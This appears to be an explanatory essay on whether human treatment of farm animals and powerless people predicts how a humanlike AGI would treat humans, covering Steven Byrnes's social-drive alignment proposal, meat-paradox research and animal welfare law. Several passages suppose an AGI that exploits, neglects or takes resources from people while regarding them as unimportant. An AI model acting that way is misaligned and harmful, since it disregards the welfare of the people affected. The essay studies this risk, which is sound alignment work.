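# What human treatment of animals and powerless people suggests about humanlike AGI

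## The argument from human conduct to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could think, plan and act across the whole range of things people do, at their level or above it. AI safety researchers ask how to give such a system motives that would keep it from harming people. One proposal is to model its motives on human social instincts, which lead people to comfort friends, keep their word and feel ashamed of cruelty. Perhaps engineers could work out how those instincts operate and build something similar into a machine. The result would be a humanlike AGI.

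Humans already have these instincts, yet they have farmed animals in confinement, enslaved one another, conquered weaker societies and let captives die. They have also cared for infants, abolished slavery and risked death to hide strangers. The dispute is over what this record implies about a machine with human motives and far more power than humans have.

### Why borrow from human instincts

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher whose work starts from neuroscience, has pursued the proposal for years. He studies brain-like AGI, which would learn by algorithms like those of the human brain, guided by a reward function. This is code that scores what happens as good or bad, and the system learns to pursue what scores well. Byrnes thinks the brain has a reward function too, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, with dozens of innate drives that make pain bad, eating when hungry good, and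 so on. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he points out that programmers could give a brain-like AGI any reward function they wanted, and that the wrong one would make it callously indifferent to human welfare. Today's leading systems are large language models, which have a different design and get most of their ability from imitating human text.

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, gives roughly this reason for looking to people for the right AGI code: if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently humanlike AGIs probably can too, and if humans can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. This argument supports only the possibility of a good outcome from such minds, not its likelihood. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues more broadly that expectations about AGI safety should draw much more on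 the intelligence of animals, especially humans, because no other general intelligence exists to learn from.

Byrnes does not want engineers to copy human instincts wholesale. Those instincts have always accompanied a human body, culture and pace of growing up, and an AGI would develop under different conditions. Some of them, such as bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst, would also be undesirable in a powerful machine.

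### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Empathy here means feeling or registering another's pleasure or distress in a way that can motivate help. A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. A person's empathy doesn't always match their moral circle. They may believe that distant strangers matter but feel nothing on hearing of their deaths, or feel a pang for a teddy bear they know has no interests.

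In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a mechanism for empathy. In this theory, innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and the way people walk, and signal that another human is present. For a fraction of a second, this signal stops the brain from attending to its own bodily feelings, so any feeling the cortex produces in that time registers as the other person's. The brain also marks the other person as friend or enemy, which determines whether their pleasure feels good or bad to the observer. Because the brain generalises from direct encounters, the same process can occur when someone merely thinks of a person far away.

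In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) sorts the resulting rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | The other is not thinking about the observer | The other is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: a friend's pleasure feels good, a friend's suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: a friend's good opinion feels good, a bad opinion feels bad |
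| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: an enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight feels good |

Byrnes would leave the two enemy rewards out of an AGI and keep the two friendly ones. Sympathy Reward makes people want to relieve suffering. Approval Reward affects behavior more broadly. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Social drives 2* that it leads people to seek credit and avoid blame, pursue prestige, follow and enforce norms, and feel pride. People feel pride because they can get a faint version of the reward at any moment by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day.

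Approval Reward has no moral content of its own, though. It pulls people toward whatever their friends and idols approve of, and Byrnes's examples of norms a person might follow for this reason include both being honest and being ruthless. It strengthens sympathy in a community that admires kindness and works against it in one that admires hardness.

Byrnes calls the specific circuits behind these rewards speculative and "oversimplified at best", and says that the neuron groups for friend and enemy are, as far as he knows, unknown to science. The theory does offer a precise account of how a creature with real sympathy could still treat others terribly.

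### How sympathy fails, and why it looks away

*Social drives 1* lists five ways Sympathy Reward can fail to fire when someone is suffering. First, the observer may not be thinking about the sufferer at all. Second, the observer may attend to the sufferer without seeing a person. Someone who fixes on a deformity instead of the face, or who senses the other as an automaton with no felt desires, may never trigger the flag for another human. Third, the observer may see an enemy, which reverses the sign, so the other's pain starts to feel good. Fourth, the observer may see the sufferer as unimportant. This weakens sympathy because bodily arousal multiplies the feeling, and arousal tracks how much seems to be at stake with that person. Fifth, the observer may sincerely think the sufferer is content. Sympathy follows how the other person seems to be doing, so the observer then has nothing to react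 to.

These could all be innocent errors, but in Byrnes's account sympathy itself gives people a reason to commit them. Another's suffering is unpleasant to a sympathetic observer, who can end the unpleasantness by helping or by suppressing the sympathy. Any of the five failures can suppress it. The observer can look away, or reason their way to the view that the victim is hostile, subhuman, trivial or all right. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, reasoning steered toward a conclusion that suits the reasoner. Byrnes thinks all of these happen in practice.

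In a comment under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes illustrates the choice between responding to distress and shutting it out with a walk in a park. A walker who finds one piece of litter may pick it up, but one who finds a dumpster's worth goes to another part of the park. Similarly, shutting out distress becomes more attractive as the distress becomes more overwhelming. A designer therefore could not make an AGI reliably kind just by strengthening Sympathy Reward, because that would also increase the incentive to look away.

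Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep their attention on a suffering friend. He suggests that they do so partly because of Approval Reward (it is pleasant to picture oneself as compassionate), partly because anxiety draws their attention back, and partly out of love and the wish to be with other people. An engineer could try to strengthen these influences. *Notes on technical alignment* suggests making it innately rewarding for the AGI to pay attention to people, and giving it detectors tuned to human faces and speech. It still lists the AGI's moral circle among its main concerns, because the AGI might come to regard people roughly as most people regard bacteria.

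### The inference

Put as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans have empathy, and it sometimes moves them to help others at a cost to themselves.
2. Where humans hold great power over others, they often exploit or neglect them all the same.
3. A humanlike AGI would have motives similar to human ones, and greater power over people than people have had over their victims.
4. So a humanlike AGI might exploit or neglect people.

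The argument supports only the "might" in its conclusion. It works as a warning against treating human instincts as a guarantee of good behavior. A forecast would require knowing how often the powerful behave badly, which premise 2 leaves vague, and how much similarity premise 3 assumes. An AGI designed without spite, for example, would already differ from humans. People would also write the AGI's reward function, whereas pigs had no influence on human motives. But the power gap could make things worse than the human record suggests, and Byrnes worries that following norms may depend on some chance of getting caught.

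The best-known version comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *Homo Deus*, he writes that anyone who wonders how super-intelligent cyborgs would treat ordinary humans should start with how humans treat less intelligent animals. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect but calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe". Harari's superhumans are largely upgraded people, so they would inherit human motives. Premise 3 therefore needs little argument in their case, but it does need one for an AGI built from scratch.

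Robin Hanson, in *On Homo Deus*, quotes Harari as holding that once technology can re-engineer minds, something will begin that present-day people "cannot comprehend". This is awkward for Harari's position, because if it were right, the treatment of pigs would tell us very little about what comes next. Hanson disagrees with the claim and complains that Harari offers no argument for it. He expects that machine minds smarter than people, by which he means emulations (software copies of human brains), may keep many human values for an important period. If so, human conduct is relevant evidence about how those minds would behave, but their having human values is not in itself reassuring, because the record of minds with those values is what is in question.

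A more hostile critic, Norman Lewis (2016), attacks premise 2 in *Homo Deus – humanity diminished*. Lewis says that industrial farming comes from a market economy, in which animals are commodities for profit, and not from any inherent human inhumanity. Even if so, the farmers, buyers and eaters in that economy still have empathy, and it does not stop the practice. The premise therefore still holds as a claim about what people with human instincts do under certain incentives, but the question about an AGI becomes whether it would face comparable incentives. Lewis also quotes Harari asking why humans may kill pigs if a superior AI may not kill humans. That question challenges the consistency of human ethics, and answering it would not predict what any AI will do.

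The campaign group Rise for Animals has since taken up the comparison in *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026). In it, Lindsey Soffes cites Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on an AI that takes the resources people need and tells them it is "nothing personal". Soares worries that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people at all. Soffes adds that AI learns from human writing the idea that more intelligent beings may use less intelligent ones. Both routes put people in the animals' position, but neither requires an AI with human social instincts. The argument from human conduct is more troubling for Byrnes's project because it implies that the danger could remain even if engineers gave an AI something like those instincts.

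### The opposite reading, and five questions

The same history supports a hopeful argument. jlmasterson's Effective Altruism Forum post *What success looks like for animals* cites the abolition of slavery and torture, equal rights for women and the end of laws against homosexuality in many countries. Concern for animals has grown too. By the post's figures, about 25.8 million people took part in Veganuary, a month of vegan eating, in 2025. On this reading, moral circles tend to widen, and a humanlike AGI might widen its own to include people, or start with them inside. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has claimed that humans are at least slightly kind to weak agents. Still, jlmasterson acknowledges that the circle may expand unevenly and include some species but not others. If an AGI's circle did the same, it might leave out humans.

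Whether a kindness counts as evidence depends on why it happened. In a 2017 talk on *Homo Deus* at the Carnegie Council, Harari observed that even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built mass systems of health and education, because their rulers needed soldiers and workers. He feared that states would lose that incentive once machines could do the work. An AGI with no use for human labour would have no reason to enslave people, but it would also lack this reason to keep them healthy. One can ask the same five questions of every case to distinguish care from self-interest, and cruelty from circumstance.

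1. How large was the power gap, meaning the difference between the two sides in the ability to harm, resist or bargain?
2. What did the strong gain from the weak?
3. Could the weak retaliate or bargain?
4. How did the strong see the weak: as people, as enemies, as unimportant, as content with their lot, or not at all?
5. What limited the harm, and what did that limit cost the strong?

The second and third questions distinguish restraint based on self-interest from restraint based on concern for others. The fourth concerns the failures of sympathy that Byrnes describes. The fifth matters because a limit that requires the strong to give up almost nothing is weak evidence of what they would do if they had more to lose. Comparing how the cases worked implies nothing about the relative worth of the victims.

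The main worry about any such comparison is selection bias. History contains enough cruelty and reform that choosing only atrocities would seem to prove premise 2, while choosing only abolitions would seem to prove the hopeful reading. Even an impartial selection would be skewed, because massacres and rescues leave records, while a strong party that simply left a weak one alone usually leaves none. Without those uneventful cases, we can't calculate how often power leads to exploitation. Asking the same questions about cruel and kind cases removes some of the bias but can't restore the missing cases, so the record is better evidence about how exploitation starts and stops than about how often a powerful humanlike mind would choose it.

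## Factory farming and the denial of animal minds

Farm animals cannot retaliate or bargain, and farmers decide when they breed, where they live and when they die. No case in human history has a wider power gap. People also want what the animals provide, so almost any restraint has to come from farmers, their customers or their governments.

Humans raise and kill more than 200 billion vertebrates a year, about 25 for every person alive, according to *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025), an essay in the magazine *Nautilus*. More than 80 billion of these are land animals, mostly chickens, and nearly all the rest are farmed fish. The fish figure is less certain because official statistics record fish by weight. Fishing also kills a much larger number of wild fish. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that industrial farms hold about three-quarters of the world's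 farmed land animals and about 99% of those in the United States.

Egg producers in many countries keep hens in battery cages too small for a hen to spread her wings. They often trim the birds' beaks because crowded hens peck and injure one another. Hatcheries kill the male chicks, which lay no eggs and grow too slowly to sell as meat. Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, live on the floors of crowded sheds. Breeders have selected them to reach slaughter weight at about six weeks, and some birds' legs or hearts fail from growing so fast. Pig farmers commonly confine pregnant sows in gestation crates, which are stalls too narrow to turn around in. Workers cut off piglets' tails and castrate many of the males, often without pain relief. In many chicken plants, workers hang conscious birds upside down by the legs, and a conveyor pulls their heads through electrified water to stun them before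 a blade cuts their necks. Large pig plants often stun pigs with carbon dioxide, which makes them gasp and struggle before they pass out.

Farmers lose money when animals die or stop growing, so self-interest sets a minimum standard of treatment. That standard is low, because an animal can gain weight, lay eggs or give milk while suffering badly from crowding. Better disease control can lower it further. According to the *Nautilus* essay, software that spots sick animals early also reduces the risk of an outbreak, which had limited how many animals a firm could put in a shed. Lewis Bollard (2023), in *What Could AI Mean for Animals?*, a newsletter for the funder Open Philanthropy, notes that the meat industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter but largely shunned technologies that mainly help the animals, such as a vaccine that replaces surgical castration and a test that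 reveals a chick's sex before it hatches. Some countries ban particular cages and cruel practices, but otherwise the animals' treatment depends on what customers will tolerate.

### The meat paradox

Customers seem to think of these animals as beings that can feel, not as machines. Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2021), in *The 'me' in meat*, asked British meat eaters to rate farm animals on scales from 1 to 7. In the comparison groups of two experiments, the average was about 5.2 for the animals' capacity for things like memory, fear and pain, and about 4.8 for how much they suffer in slaughterhouses. The same people rated the wrongness of eating meat at about 2.8. On average, then, they believed the animals suffer but still ate meat. They were paid online participants, so the averages may not hold for the whole country.

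People care about animals and also eat them, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. The usual explanation draws on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find a clash between their beliefs and conduct unpleasant and try to end it. Meat eaters can end it by giving up meat or by deciding that the animal has little mind, and therefore little capacity to suffer. Researchers call the second response denial of mind, and it closely resembles the motivated failures of sympathy in Byrnes's theory.

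Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave some participants dried beef and others dried nuts, then asked them about a cow. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also lowered the mental capacities they credited to the cow, though only indirectly. Leach and colleagues point out that people sometimes infer their attitudes from their own behavior, so someone who has just eaten beef may conclude that they can't care much about cows, which could explain these results without guilt.

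*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments with Australian students. In one, 63 meat eaters rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, including pain, memory and planning, and said whether they would eat each animal. The more mental capacity people saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it. The correlation across the 32 animals was −0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. People may play down the minds of animals they eat, or they may avoid eating animals that seem more aware, and the correlation doesn't show which.

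In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, a preregistered replication with 959 American meat eaters, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that people were less willing to eat the animals they saw as having more mind, with a correlation of −0.45 across animals. People broadly agree on which animals are clever and which are food, but individuals who saw more mind in animals were only barely less willing to eat them (−0.06). The sample left out vegetarians, so it missed anyone who had given up meat because of their opinion of animal minds. Even the correlation across animals depends on which ones researchers choose. Jacobs and colleagues cite another team that sampled mostly mammals and birds and found no link.

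Bastian and colleagues also tested whether knowing an animal's fate changes how people see its mind. They showed 66 meat-eating students pictures of a cow and a sheep. One caption said the animal would move to other paddocks to graze, and the other said it would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. The students rated the animal bound for slaughter lower across 15 mental capacities. Jacobs and colleagues repeated this experiment. *Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) reports two variations with American meat eaters, some of whom saw a picture of the slaughter itself.

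| Experiment | Participants | Mind rating, grazing animal (1–7) | Mind rating, slaughtered animal (1–7) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, caption only | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, caption only | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, study 1, slaughter picture | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues, study 2, slaughter picture | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.18 |
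| Tan and colleagues, study 2, caption only | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 |

Jacobs and colleagues report an effect size (*d*) of 0.30, and Tan and colleagues later reported 0.15 for their first study, but the two figures are in different units and can't be compared directly. Jacobs and colleagues divided the drop by how much the change varied from person to person, while Tan and colleagues divided it by how much the ratings themselves varied. In points on the scale, most of the results are close. The exception is the caption without a slaughter picture in Tan and colleagues' second study, which produced a drop indistinguishable from zero.

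Bastian and Jacobs always showed the grazing animal first, so ratings might have drifted down for reasons unrelated to slaughter. Tan and colleagues randomised the order in their first study and found that it made no difference. The drop is small but fairly well established.

### Is the denial motivated?

The best evidence for a motive comes from Bastian and colleagues' experiment with roast meat. They recruited 128 students for what they described as a study of consumer behavior, and warned them that they might have to eat meat. Eight declined, leaving 120. Each student first rated the mind of a cow or a sheep, then wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Half expected to taste the meat afterwards, and the other half an apple. Before tasting anything, they rated the other animal's mind.

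The average rating barely moved in the group expecting apples, from 4.40 to 4.38, but fell from 4.31 to 4.03 in the group expecting meat. Both groups had thought about meat production, so the reminder alone can't explain the difference, which seems to come from the prospect of eating the animal. Students whose ratings fell further also reported slightly less negative feeling (a correlation of −0.19), as one would expect if denial relieves discomfort. Tan and colleagues found a similar link in one of their two studies. Jacobs and colleagues did not attempt to repeat the roast-meat experiment, and neither it nor the dried-beef study seems to have had a direct replication.

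Other tests have given the theory less support. If people deny animal minds because caring about animals conflicts with eating them, those who care more should show stronger denial. Tan and colleagues found that neither empathy nor felt closeness to animals predicted stronger denial. Commitment to eating meat predicted it, but only in their second study.

Leach and colleagues tested whether people deny animal minds to protect their self-image. They had some meat eaters write about a cherished personal value, which tends to make people less defensive, before answering questions about meat. In two experiments with 491 people in total, those who did this rated eating meat about 0.4 points more wrong on a seven-point scale. A pre-registered experiment with 719 people did not reproduce this effect. The writing did not change beliefs about animal minds in any of the experiments. Some motive probably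 leads people to rate an animal's mind lower when they are about to eat it, but guilt is only one possibility. People may also find the thought of butchery so unpleasant that they play down the harm, whether or not they feel responsible for it.

### Clever pigs

People can also accept that an animal has a mind and treat that as irrelevant. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) first asked about an invented alien species, the trablans, so that participants would have no eating habits to defend. The 59 American participants imagined that scientists on another planet were considering hunting trablans for food. When trablans were described as intelligent, 94% voted against the hunt, compared with 61% when they were described as unintelligent. So people do treat intelligence as a reason to leave an animal alone.

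Piazza and Loughnan next had 143 British pork eaters read about pigs, tapirs or trablans. The text described the animal as either cleverer or less clever than a dog and said that a group of people ate it. The researchers combined participants' answers to questions about guilt and wrongness into a moral standing score from 0 to 100.

| Animal | Standing when less clever than a dog | Standing when cleverer than a dog |
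|---|---|---|
| Pig | 43.7 | 52.7 |
| Tapir | 62.2 | 78.3 |
| Trablan | 54.4 | 77.2 |

Intelligence clearly raised the standing of tapirs and trablans, while the nine-point rise for pigs could have been chance. The difference between the three rises could also have been chance (*p* = .319), so these figures don't establish Piazza and Loughnan's inference that intelligence stops mattering once the animal is one's own food. There is firmer evidence that pigs ranked well below equally intelligent tapirs. People who believed that animals matter in proportion to their intelligence would have ranked the two equally.

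A further study of 117 British pork eaters gives stronger evidence. Some judged pigs' moral standing for themselves, and others judged on behalf of "John", a dog owner whose favorite food is bacon. Evidence of pigs' intelligence raised the standing people thought John would give them from 29 to 60, but raised people's own scores only from 33 to 43. This time the difference was statistically significant (*p* = .018), and Piazza and Loughnan found the same pattern in a second dataset of 168 people. Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age* summarises a similar study with cows. Adults expected John to feel bad about eating hamburgers but didn't change their own view, whereas children answered the same way from either perspective.

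Part of the gap may arise because people overestimate how easily facts persuade others. But the pork eaters did accept the facts about pigs' intelligence, which they rated 5.75 out of 7 after reading the flattering version and 3.14 after the unflattering one. They still gave the intelligent pig little more moral weight.

### Why the practice goes on

A drop of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale seems too small to sustain an industry of this size. Even after the drop, the American samples rated the animals' minds above the middle of the scale. The experiments show a bias in judgment, but none tracked what participants bought afterwards, so its effect on demand is unknown.

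The experiments could also understate the effect. Bastian and colleagues suggest that repeated discomfort over a lifetime may change how people see the animals they eat, until eating them causes little conflict. Most of the denial would then have happened before the experiments, which would measure only what was left. This is plausible but hard to test, because people would give the same ratings whether their beliefs grew out of guilt or came from their parents.

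Ignorance explains part of the behavior. Few customers have seen the inside of a broiler shed, and according to the *Nautilus* essay, automation will remove the workers who now report abuses. But some of the ignorance is deliberate. *Unpalatable truths* (Leach, Piazza and colleagues, 2022) found that among 311 British meat eaters, those more committed to meat tended to avoid information about the sentience of food animals more. The correlation was 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in avoidance, so most of it has other causes. In later studies, committed meat eaters also closed web pop-ups about food animals' minds sooner, but showed no such reluctance about dogs. Some distortions don't depend on wanting meat. *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?* reports memory experiments in which, a week after reading about animals, both meat eaters and people who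 don't eat meat drifted toward denying that the animals had minds.

Many people also sincerely believe that animals matter less. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) describes speciesism as a ranking that puts humans above other animals and some animals above others. People can apply such a ranking even when they have nothing to gain from it. *The Inner Lives of "Food Animals"*, in *Scientific American*, recounts a 2011 study in which Boyka Bratanova and two colleagues told American participants about tree kangaroos in Papua New Guinea. Participants who learned that people there eat the kangaroos judged the animals less capable of suffering. The participants presumably had no plans to eat tree kangaroo, so thinking of the animal as food seems to have been enough to change their judgment.

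The ranking of some animals above others is common enough in human writing that AI models have absorbed it. A *Nautilus* article reports that when GPT-4 was asked in October 2023 about a farmer who poisons a neighbor's animals, it usually didn't mention cruelty unless the animals were dogs or cats. When ChatGPT was asked about fish in November 2025, it did mention the animals' suffering. It is hard to tell whether such a ranking is sincere or self-serving, because people in a culture that eats pigs have good reason to teach their children that pigs rank low.

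Habit and price explain more of the daily meat buying. People learn from their culture what counts as food before they think about it, so most meals involve no decision about animals. Jacobs and colleagues note, for example, that Australians seemed to find kangaroo more edible than Americans did. Industrial methods also make meat cheap, which raises demand and the number of animals kept in sheds, while a farmer who gives each pig more room has higher costs than competitors who don't. This gives some support to Norman Lewis's point about markets, because customers with ordinary sympathy can do great harm when they see only a package and a price.

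The most likely explanation is that people keep buying factory-farmed products out of habit and because of price, and that this doesn't trouble them much because they rank farm animals low. Motivated denial probably matters most when something might change their minds, such as an article about clever pigs or a campaign against cages. In Byrnes's terms, the most common failures of sympathy here would be not thinking of the animal or thinking it unimportant. Better information would not fix either one. An AGI could similarly understand human suffering accurately and still give it little weight.

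### Meat and wealth

As people have grown richer, they have so far mostly bought more meat, even though they can more easily pay for kinder farming or go without it. This suggests that price is not the main obstacle to treating farm animals better. Worldwide, the meat supply per person has roughly doubled since the early 1960s, while the population has more than doubled. In China, the supply per person rose from under 5 kilograms a year to around 60 as the country grew richer. Culture affects how strong the link between wealth and meat is, and people in India still eat very little meat despite decades of economic growth.

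Meat consumption has levelled off in several rich countries, but it remains high. A shift from beef to chicken has increased the number of animals killed, because one cow yields as much meat as well over a hundred chickens. Bollard observes that humanity already has enough wealth to end factory farming many times over but chooses not to.

For rich consumers, the cost of sparing farm animals has fallen as a share of income, yet most haven't paid it. This is a problem for the hope that a very powerful AGI would treat people well because doing so would take almost none of its resources. The comparison is imperfect because people who give up meat lose a pleasure they enjoy several times a day, and an AGI might get nothing comparable from mistreating humans.

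Bollard is a little more hopeful about the long run, mainly because AI might help produce food from cells that is tastier and more nutritious than meat, while animals' bodies will always limit how efficient farming can become. Factory farming could then shrink without anyone caring more about pigs, because people would no longer want their meat.

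## Animal welfare law

For two centuries, lawmakers have limited cruelty to animals while leaving people free to farm and kill them. Historians call this kind of reform amelioration, a word British politicians also used for laws that softened slavery before Parliament ended it. Animal welfare laws suggest how much people will give up for beings who can offer nothing in return.

In 1822 Richard Martin, an Irish member of the British Parliament, secured an act that fined people up to five pounds for wantonly and cruelly beating or ill-treating horses, cattle or sheep. *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025), from the British farming ministry Defra, calls it the world's first known animal welfare law, though the Massachusetts colony had forbidden cruelty to domestic animals in 1641. Martin's Act was aimed at carters who flogged their horses, and they lost very little money by obeying it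 because flogging earned them very little.

Factory farming made the question harder, because confinement does earn money. Ruth Harrison described the new methods in *Animal Machines* (1964), and the public outcry led the British government to appoint a committee under the zoologist Francis Brambell. In 1965 the committee concluded that farm animals should at least be able to turn round, groom themselves, get up, lie down and stretch their limbs, but it did not recommend abolishing the battery cage. In 1979 a British advisory council broadened Brambell's list into the "five freedoms": freedom from hunger and thirst; from discomfort; from pain, injury and disease; from fear and distress; and freedom to behave normally. Farm inspectors and welfare schemes around the world still use them, mostly as guidance rather than enforceable rights.

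A European Union directive of 1999 gave egg farmers until 2012 to stop using barren battery cages. It still allowed "enriched" cages, which have a nest, a perch and some litter. The minimum space per hen rose from 450 square centimetres under the older rules to 750, a gain of about half a sheet of A4 paper. Thirteen member states missed the deadline.

### The American exemptions

In the United States, the federal Animal Welfare Act excludes animals raised for food, so their protection on farms falls mainly to the states. Every state has a cruelty law, but most exempt customary or commonly accepted farming practices. Someone who kept a dog for months in a crate too narrow for it to turn around in would risk prosecution, but a farmer who kept a sow that way usually would not, because many other farmers do the same. These exemptions in effect let the industry's own practices determine what counts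 as cruelty. In 2008, New Jersey's highest court rejected one version of this approach when it struck down a state rule that treated whatever agricultural colleges routinely taught as humane.

The federal Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires plants to make cattle, pigs, sheep and other livestock insensible to pain before workers hoist or cut them. The Department of Agriculture doesn't count poultry as livestock, so the act leaves out well over nine in ten of the land animals Americans kill for food. Congress justified the law as a way to prevent needless suffering, and also to make work safer, improve products and save the plants money.

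### California's Proposition 12

Californians went further than most in 2008, when they approved Proposition 2, which required farms in the state to give hens, veal calves and pregnant sows enough room to turn around and stretch their limbs. The text gave no measurements, and some producers argued that bigger cages would comply. California's egg farmers also faced competition from cheaper eggs laid by caged hens elsewhere, and in 2010 the legislature applied the rule to all whole eggs sold in the state.

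California voters passed Proposition 12 in 2018, with more than 7.5 million votes in favor, or 63%, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* (2026). Each sow must have at least 24 square feet, compared with about 14 in a typical crate, and each veal calf at least 43. Hens must live cage-free. The rules apply to sellers as well as farmers, so California shops may not sell eggs, veal or uncooked whole cuts of pork from animals kept below the standard, wherever the farm is.

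The measure still leaves out a great deal. Farmers may keep a sow in a crate from five days before she is due to give birth until her piglets are weaned. The rules don't cover ground pork, sausages or broiler chickens, and they require extra space for breeding pigs but not for pigs raised for meat.

The pork industry sued, arguing that because California raises very few pigs, the state was in practice regulating farms elsewhere, in breach of the Constitution's limits on state interference with national trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine Supreme Court justices rejected the argument that a state law is automatically invalid if its main effects fall outside the state. By five votes to four, the court also threw out the claim that the law's burdens on trade outweighed its benefits. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that voters, not judges, should weigh the treatment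 of pigs against the price of pork.

Economists at the US Department of Agriculture compared supermarket prices in the first months of enforcement and found that the covered cuts of pork cost about 20% more than they otherwise would have, with pork loin up about 41%. The increase may shrink as more farms convert, as it did for eggs under the earlier rules. The agricultural economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that those rules made eggs in California about a third more expensive at first and about 9% more expensive later. They also estimated that the state had about 35% fewer hens than it would have had without the rules, though some of the lost production moved to other states.

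The effect on the number of animals in crates is harder to determine. According to Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaign group's fact sheet, California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, make up 6% of the US pork market, and over 45% of American pork already comes from farms without gestation crates. If so, supplying both states would take the output of around 360,000 of the country's roughly six million sows. The group concludes that crate-free supply is seven times demand, but that ratio is too high because many crate-free pens give each sow less than 24 square feet.

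The industry then turned to Congress. The Save Our Bacon Act, which the Iowa Republican Ashley Hinson introduced in 2025, would let states regulate their own farms but bar them from imposing those standards on out-of-state producers. Proposition 12's pork rules would then have little effect, since California buys nearly all its pork from other states. The House passed a farm bill with almost the same language, but the Senate Agriculture Committee rejected that language 11 to 10. On 4 December, SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026) reported a warning from a group of House Republicans that insisting on it could sink the whole bill. Negotiators left it out of the text they released two days later. Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override such state laws. Congress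 has until 11 December to pass the bill, according to Cameron's *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (2026).

The law survived only partly because of concern for pigs. The Center for a Humane Economy's fact sheet begins with Chinese ownership of American pork companies and discusses states' rights at length. Humane World Action Fund lists more than 5,300 farmers and producers who opposed the override, some of whom stood to lose a market if it passed.

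### Europe and Britain in late 2026

The EU has promised more than California but has delivered less so far. Nearly 1.4 million people signed End the Cage Age, a petition under the EU's citizens' initiative procedure, and in 2021 the European Commission pledged that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban on caged farming. It missed that deadline, and the petition's organisers sued. On 25 November 2026 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken its duty by failing to publish a new timetable. The ruling is narrow. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) explains that the duty lasts only as long as the Commission intends to act, and warns that the decision could discourage it from making dated promises.

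The Commission has said it will propose rules for chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027. It has given no date for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese or quail, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). A leaked draft, described in FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026), would give existing egg farms 12 years to stop using cages. About 135 million hens, just over a third of the EU flock, live in enriched cages. The draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks after five years. The Commission estimates that the two changes together would raise egg prices by about 0.53%. It was due to present the proposal on 9 December.

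The British government has proposed a shorter timetable, banning new enriched cages from 2027 and all of them by 2032, but hasn't adopted it. FarmingUK's *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under proposed cage ban* (2026) reported in October that the government had yet to respond to its consultation, which closed in March. Barn eggs would cost an estimated 5p to 8p more per dozen to produce. The National Farmers' Union opposes a ban without matching limits on imports, because shops could otherwise replace British cage eggs with foreign ones. A consultation on ending carbon dioxide stunning of pigs runs until 21 December 2026. Reform of farrowing crates, which hold sows around the time they give birth, is further off. Compassion in World Farming's *Help End the Cage Age for mother pigs* objects that one option, "flexible farrowing", would still allow up to ten days of caging at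 a time.

### Whether reform helps or entrenches

Gary Francione, an American law professor, thinks campaigners should stop seeking animal welfare laws. In *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995), he argues that because animals are legally property, courts weigh an animal's interest in not suffering against its owner's interest in using it. The owner nearly always wins, because the law treats suffering as necessary whenever it serves an accepted use. The law mostly prohibits cruelty that gains the owner nothing. Francione also argues that reform makes people more comfortable with exploiting animals, since those who believe the animals had decent lives feel free to go on eating them. He wants advocates to promote veganism and the end of animal use instead.

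The American exemptions and the savings Congress hoped for from humane slaughter fit this theory closely. The blog post *Why Banning Cages Isn't Ending Confinement* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2025) makes a similar argument about Britain, predicting that the end of hen cages will stabilise an industry under pressure. Proposition 12 fits less well. It raised costs, and the pork industry spent years trying to get rid of it, which would be odd if the law mainly made pork easier to sell.

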